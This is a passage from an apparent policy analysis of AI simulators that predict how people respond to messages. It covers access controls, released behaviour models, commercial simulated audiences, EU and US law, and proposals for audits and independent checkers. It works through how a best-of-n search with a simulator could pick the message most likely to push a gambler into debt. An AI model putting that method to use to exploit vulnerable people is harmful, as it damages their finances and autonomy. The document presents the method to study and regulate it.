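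The open tier would be almost no help in finding persuasive messages, because nobody can use it to test a new text. The restricted tier could be very helpful, though, since the simulated people can respond to any text a researcher gives them. Most of the protection therefore depends on the review and on what happens afterwards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), the team logs how researchers use each simulation, so that participants can see how their own is being used. Park compares a simulation to genomic data and thinks it should belong to the person it represents.

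The team worked with its university's ethics board for more than six months on how to obtain consent. It told participants that it would replace their names but could not promise complete anonymity, and that future models might infer more about them than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the team will try to honour requests to remove their data. It can offer to remove data only because it has not released the simulations for download.

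These rules protect the 1,052 participants more than they protect people whom someone might manipulate with a similar simulator. This fits the risks named in Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, which include over-reliance, privacy and reputation. The team has published its code so that other researchers can build simulations from their own data. It paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of tests, so paying 1,000 people would cost about $60,000 before bonuses and recruitment fees. Shorter interviews might be enough, since accuracy on the survey, relative to people's own consistency, fell only from 85% to 79% when the team removed a random 80% of each transcript. A company could therefore build similar simulations of its own customers without applying to anyone for access.

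### What developers of behaviour models release

Other researchers have published their models outright. In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act out 244 psychological patterns, such as conformity and deference to authority. Wang and Yang's team, Zhou's team and Ye's team all warn about misuse in the papers that announce their releases.

| Model | What its makers released | Uses they warn about or advise against |
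|---|---|---|
| OdysSim (Zhou and colleagues) | Models, training data, tests and training methods | Impersonating people, producing manipulative dialogue on a large scale, and making systems more engaging at users' expense |
| HumanLLM (Wang and colleagues) | Models, data and code | Social engineering, political messaging and automated negotiation |
| Chiron (Ye and colleagues) | Model, data and code | Targeted persuasion, unauthorized profiling, and automated decisions about credit or hiring |

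The makers have little power to enforce these warnings. Zhou and colleagues rely on research-oriented licensing, guidance on intended uses, and filters that removed personal information from the data. Wang and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for misuse, but they can't monitor a model on someone else's computer. Ye and colleagues say Chiron is only for scientific research. Such terms might restrain a bank with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but not an anonymous fraudster. In Shevlane's terms, the makers have set rules for use but can't control modification or reproduction.

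There are also good reasons to publish. Wang and colleagues want outsiders to examine their data for bias, and other researchers can use open models to build better checkers. Publication also adds little danger if general-purpose language models can already do the same things. Zhou and colleagues' model averaged 64.6 on their 23 tests, while three leading general-purpose models averaged between 64.8 and 65.5. The larger HumanLLM model scored 73.6% on how well it combined several psychological patterns in one character, below Gemini 3 Pro (85.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79.5%) but above GPT-5 (43.4%). HumanLLM was also trained on conversations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so much of its information about people was already available to anyone with access to Claude.

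None of these scores measures how well a model ranks persuasive messages, though Chiron's results come closer. Across 25 effects from eight experiments, the specialised model's predicted effect sizes correlated at 0.873 with the real ones, compared with 0.540 to 0.703 for the other models. The effects come from different experiments, so this figure can't be used as r in the best-of-n formula. But anyone can download the specialised model, and its result suggests that specialised training can make a model noticeably better at predicting what changes people's behaviour.

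### What guarding one simulator achieves

Despite these public models, a developer may still do some good by guarding a simulator that is more accurate than all of them. A searcher without access to it must use his best alternative, so he loses the extra gain that comes from the difference between the guarded simulator's accuracy, r, and the alternative's, r₀. In the loan example with 1,000 candidates, he loses 3.9 percentage points if r is 0.9 and r₀ is 0.3, but 2.6 points if public models improve until r₀ is 0.5. If r were 0.5 and a public model had raised r₀ to 0.45, he would lose only 0.3 points. Guarding is therefore most valuable for a simulator accurate enough for strict certificates, and no current simulator is close to that accuracy.

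This reply assumes that the lead lasts. Constantin reports Moonshot's claim that its open-weight model rivals the best American models at coding, so a lead based on general ability may be short. A lead based on the training method could also disappear quickly, since Zhou and colleagues trained their model on 62 public datasets, using eight graphics processors in a single machine. Private records of what people did after reading particular texts would be much harder to copy. A developer that has tracked thousands of borrowers' transactions for thirty days has data that public models lack, so it should guard those records at least as carefully as the simulator.

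The reply also depends on the access controls working and the holder not exploiting the simulator. Even then, people remain exposed to manipulation that uses public models or no model.

Simulators could also help protect readers. The man's email provider could run each incoming message through a simulator and warn him if it predicted that the message would lead him to borrow and gamble. Unlike restricting access to a simulator, this could protect him from messages that a person wrote without one or found using a public model.

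How well screening works depends on whether the screen's simulator is more accurate than the lender's and on whether the two make the same errors. Suppose both have r = 0.5, the screen flags the 5% of messages with the highest predicted harm, and ordinary messages vary as much as the lender's drafts. If the lender uses the same simulator as the screen, the screen will almost certainly flag the best of his 1,000 drafts. A message that passes gains him at most about 1.6 points, half of what he could gain without the screen. If he uses a different simulator whose errors are unrelated to the screen's, the screen flags his best draft only about 19% of the time. Raising the screen's accuracy to r = 0.9 increases that to about 42%.

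A screen for manipulative messages that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones would give someone who receives forty ordinary messages a day about two false warnings, and he might soon ignore all warnings. A stricter threshold would reduce the false warnings but let more manipulative messages through. Some mistakes could also do harm, for instance if the screen hid a blunt letter from a debt charity because it predicted that the letter would distress him. Showing a warning beside a message would be safer than blocking it, although the warning would still influence how he reads the message.

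Screening works only if the software can check a message before the man receives it, which is realistic for email but not for a phone call or a conversation in a betting shop. It also requires giving many people access to a good simulator, which conflicts with guarding it. If every phone had a copy, anyone who extracted it could misuse it, while running the screen on a company's servers would let the company read the man's messages. Email providers already process their users' messages, so they could screen those messages without publishing the simulator or sending the messages to another company.

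## What law and company policy ask of those who hold a simulator

An email provider that screens messages for its users may also sell advertising. If its simulator can predict which messages would lead a user with gambling debts to borrow, the provider can warn him about them or charge a lender for sending him one. Access controls don't prevent the second use, because the provider already has the right to run the simulator.

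Suppose a lender pays the provider £50 for each new borrower. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 1,000 messages added 3.2 percentage points to the share of readers who borrowed. With a million readers, the provider would earn an extra £1.6 million. Warning those readers would earn it no money, though users who noticed might become more loyal.

### The market for simulated audiences

Companies already sell simulated audiences to other businesses. Simile, a Californian start-up, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, led the research that simulated 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. In an interview for Latent Space's *Simulation*, Park says that Simile recruits people from the population a client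 wants to study and models them with their consent. Some of its data come from experiments where people shop online and receive what they buy, so their choices have real consequences.

Clients can then survey the simulated people, hold focus groups with them, or compare products and messages. According to Simile's *The Simulation Company*, clients also rehearse earnings calls, model the outcomes of lawsuits and test policy changes. Dina reports that CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

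Simile's main rival, Aaru, simulates populations and doesn't claim to predict what a particular person will do next. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients begs them to question* that Aaru builds these populations from data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. Its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the accounting firm EY. In an EY survey, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%, and Aaru's simulated respondents gave about 40%. One question chosen by the seller is weak evidence, but a lender would gladly pay for a simulator that predicts people's behaviour better than they can predict it themselves.

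None of these accounts describes a client using simulated people to manipulate anyone, and most of the uses are ordinary market research. A company can test whether simulated patients understand a leaflet, to find mistakes in it. It can also run a best-of-n search, generating hundreds of leaflets and keeping the one that gets the most simulated patients to take their medicine. That search is harmless if the leaflets differ only in how clearly they explain the benefits and side effects. But if some exaggerate the danger of missing a dose, the winning leaflet may be the most frightening one, and the company couldn't tell this from the score.

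Aaru's *How a simulation works* gives an example of such a search, in which an invented grocery chain looks for the claim that gives loyal shoppers a reason to switch to its own brand. A lower price would be a good reason. But a lender could ask in the same way for the claim that gives people in debt a reason to borrow again, and whether Aaru accepted that request would depend on Aaru's own policy.

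Park says Simile has not yet worked much in politics because it wants guardrails in place first. Aaru's customers include political campaigns, according to *Sources*, a report on Aaru's fundraising. In one version of its launch text, *Announcing our $100M Series A*, Simile acknowledges that people could use simulators to manipulate society and promises safeguards against misuse. The version on its main website omits this passage. Simile may still have those safeguards, but outsiders can't verify such a general promise.

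### The European Union's bans on manipulation

Suppose the man lives in an EU country. (Britain has its own version of the EU's data protection law but no equivalent of its AI Act.) He has shared his betting records with two companies so that they can protect him from harmful answers. One, the protector, uses the records only for that purpose. The other, the seller, also uses them to sell him loans.

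The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act on using AI to manipulate people or exploit vulnerable people have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of these two bans unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

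The ban on manipulation has four conditions, all of which must hold, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
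4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The protector could send answer C, which shames the man into refusing the loan, without breaking the ban, because refusing the loan does him no significant harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban applies only when there is both process harm and outcome harm.

The seller probably breaks the ban if it lies to him about the loan and he ends up with debts he can't repay. If it sends him answer B, the case is much weaker, because answer B is entirely true. The seller chose it because the simulator predicted that he would borrow, but a regulator might not regard that choice as a manipulative technique. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission also recommends interpreting the bans narrowly.

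The third condition is hard to prove for any one person. An ordinary message might lead 10% of readers to borrow, and the chosen message 13.2%. If the chosen message puts nobody off, about a quarter of those who borrow after reading it do so because of it, but nobody can tell which people they are. The ban also covers effects on groups, however, and records showing that the seller ranked messages by how many people would borrow could help prove the seller's aim.

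The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits the seller better, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. It applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", materially distorts behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the example of insurers using AI to charge poorer customers more. Heavy debt might count as a specific economic situation, and a gambling disorder might count as a disability. But the forty people at greatest risk in the earlier example were in danger because they had lost money in the past hour, and the ban doesn't clearly cover a temporary state of mind.

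The European Commission also expects the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid it in the terms of use. A simulation company might have similar duties towards the people its clients target, although its lawyers could argue that a system that only returns predictions doesn't use any technique on anyone.

The new ban on intimate images is clearer about suppliers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the supplier never intended that use. The EU could write a similar rule for simulators, since the AI Act requires it to keep Article 5 under review. But a message chosen to exploit someone may be harder for an inspector to recognise than a forbidden image, because it can look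 like any other advertisement.

A company that breaks either ban on manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to the national regulator. In mid-2026, AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices. If the seller expected to earn £1.6 million, the scheme would still be profitable on average unless the chance of paying a fine of about £30 million were above about 5%.

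### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and still applies alongside the AI Act, can stop the seller before anyone is harmed. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their finances, health or behaviour. Both companies profile the man, which is lawful if they tell him and have a legal basis such as his consent. A prediction that he has a gambling disorder probably counts as health data, which a company usually needs explicit consent to use. This means some of the strictest rules cover the information the protector most needs.

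Purpose limitation is the rule that best separates the two companies. A company must specify why it is collecting personal data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, it must consider how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. All three factors count against using records he shared for his protection to sell him loans. In practice the seller would need his consent to the new use. He might give it without reading the request, but he can withdraw it later. He can also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the seller must then stop.

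The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Automatically refusing someone a loan would normally count. Choosing which advertisement he sees usually would not, but European data protection authorities included an exception that fits this case in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They warned that someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take them and fall further into debt. The rule could also apply to the protector if its checker withheld advice that someone badly needed. The Commission proposed changes to this rule in 2025, separately from its changes to the AI Act.

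The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. A population simulator may fall outside it if nobody can recover an individual's data from the model. A lender could then write an advertisement with the simulator and put it on a billboard outside a betting shop without processing anyone's personal data. The GDPR would apply once the lender used the simulator to decide which customers to write to.

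The United States has no federal equivalent of either law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and against unfair ones, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. For financial products, federal law also bans abusive practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's inability to protect their own interests. That ban could cover a lender who targets gamblers just after a loss, even if the EU's list of vulnerabilities does not. But federal law has no general rule of purpose limitation. Unless a state or industry-specific law applies, a company that made no promise about how it would use a gambler's records has much more freedom to reuse them.

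### Developers' own frameworks

Some AI developers have policies on manipulation that go beyond particular customers and sales. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds meant to trigger extra safeguards. It now includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. King describes this as covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind's tests build on nine studies in Britain, the United States and India. A model's success at manipulating people on one subject did not predict its success on another, and it was least effective on health. A developer that tests only advice about dietary supplements could therefore miss a model that is dangerous when it advises on investments.

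The threshold concerns direct interactions between people and an AI system. A borrower never interacts with the simulator that a lender uses to choose its emails, so the simulator could contribute to the same harm without meeting this description. The threshold also targets misuse, and a developer may not consider its own advertising business misuse.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other measures, including rules on how its models should behave, limits on their use in political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a simulator led 32,000 more people to borrow £3,000 each, the loans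 would total £96 million, far below the framework's financial threshold.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most advanced models for four major risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI has signed, so it has agreed to assess manipulation under the EU code, although it stopped tracking that risk under its own framework.

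The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose a systemic risk, so it probably would not cover a specialised simulator. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of Zhou and colleagues' simulator, on 15 trillion words or word fragments takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but a model that only predicts how readers respond may not be general enough to count as general-purpose.

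### Preconditions for using simulations in policy

Governments have reasons to persuade people too. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a paper by Luo, Arora and Guirado for an April 2026 workshop, gives the example of a simulation of immigrants. Officials could use it to design better housing and health services, or to find the enforcement strategy that would drive out the most immigrants. The paper proposes three preconditions for letting simulations inform important policy decisions.

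First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. More data may not correct these simulations, because past discrimination shaped the records researchers would check them against. Luo and colleagues would not give such simulations any significant role unless developers had also checked them against what members of the group report about their own lives.

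The second is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Members of the group should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, not just comment on finished results, and they should be able to contest how officials interpret those results. Gamblers, for example, might ask that a simulation of them count family breakdown as a harm, as well as debt.

The third is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the results. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the decision need a formal way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues point out that American discrimination law depends on tracing a decision to an identifiable person or body, which is difficult if the important choices are hidden inside a simulation. They also want developers to publish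 and update reports on how they built and validated each simulation and how clients have used it.

These preconditions work better against careless officials than hostile ones. A government that wanted to frighten immigrants into leaving would not invite them to help design the simulation, and careful validation would make its simulation more effective. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, which would leave time to set norms while the field is small enough for voluntary rules to work. The commercial market is growing faster, and its customers rarely have to explain publicly why they chose a message. Still, a company could publish much the same report about a simulated audience without revealing its trade secrets.

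### Separating the checker from the seller

The most direct way to remove the holder's conflict of interest is to have an independent body run the checker. The assistant's developer would send it draft answers, and the body would return verdicts without revealing the man's profile. The body would have no advertising business and take no commission on loans. American law similarly bars accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

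Who pays the checking body matters as much as who owns it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments whose issuers paid for the ratings. A checking body that competed for developers' fees would have a similar reason to be lenient, so a levy on all developers might be safer. An outsider could verify who owns the body, where its income comes from and what its contracts allow, but would find it much harder to verify that nobody passes profiles to a lender.

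**Independent audits.** An auditor can test an assistant without seeing the simulator, for example by creating pairs of accounts that differ only in whether the user mentions a recent gambling loss and comparing the advice they receive. The auditor would need about 200 accounts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that mentioning a loss raises the share of replies recommending a loan from 10% to 20%. Regulators could run this test, and so could journalists if the terms of use allowed it. But an invented user has no real betting records, so the test would miss targeting based on data from a bank or betting company. An auditor with legal powers could inspect those data flows and check the simulator's predictions against what happened to real users, which outsiders cannot do.

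A company could record the purpose of each search, which response it scored and which message it sent. If the company published a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day, anyone who later saw the log could check that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint would not show that the entries were true. A lender could record its purpose as "testing whether customers understand the terms" and still choose the message that sold the most loans.

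An auditor could catch this by examining which drafts the assistant chooses. If it writes twelve drafts of each reply and chooses among them for reasons unrelated to borrowing, the draft most likely to make the reader borrow should be chosen for about 50 of every 600 replies. If it is chosen for 300, the stated purpose is doubtful. A clear explanation of a good loan may also lead people to take it, so the auditor would have to read the chosen drafts before drawing a conclusion. The auditor would also need the rejected drafts, which a company that wanted to hide its purpose would have a reason to delete.

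**Duties to the user.** The law could impose a duty on anyone who models a person in order to advise him. They would have to act in his interests, as lawyers and doctors must for their clients and patients. The man would then have to show only that the seller used his profile for its own benefit and against his interests, not that it distorted his behaviour or caused significant harm. The seller would also find it harder to use his consent as a defence, just as a lawyer can't escape a serious conflict of interest merely by getting a client to tick a box.

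An outsider could learn from the company's terms whether it accepts the duty, but would usually need a court order to check whether it complies. The man may never suspect that a simulator chose the message he received, so regulators or consumer groups would need the power to bring cases on behalf of many users at once. The permissions and logs that Bonagiri and colleagues propose for digital twins could supply some of the evidence. The duty would also have to extend beyond advisers, since a lender that models the man without advising him could otherwise say it owed him nothing.
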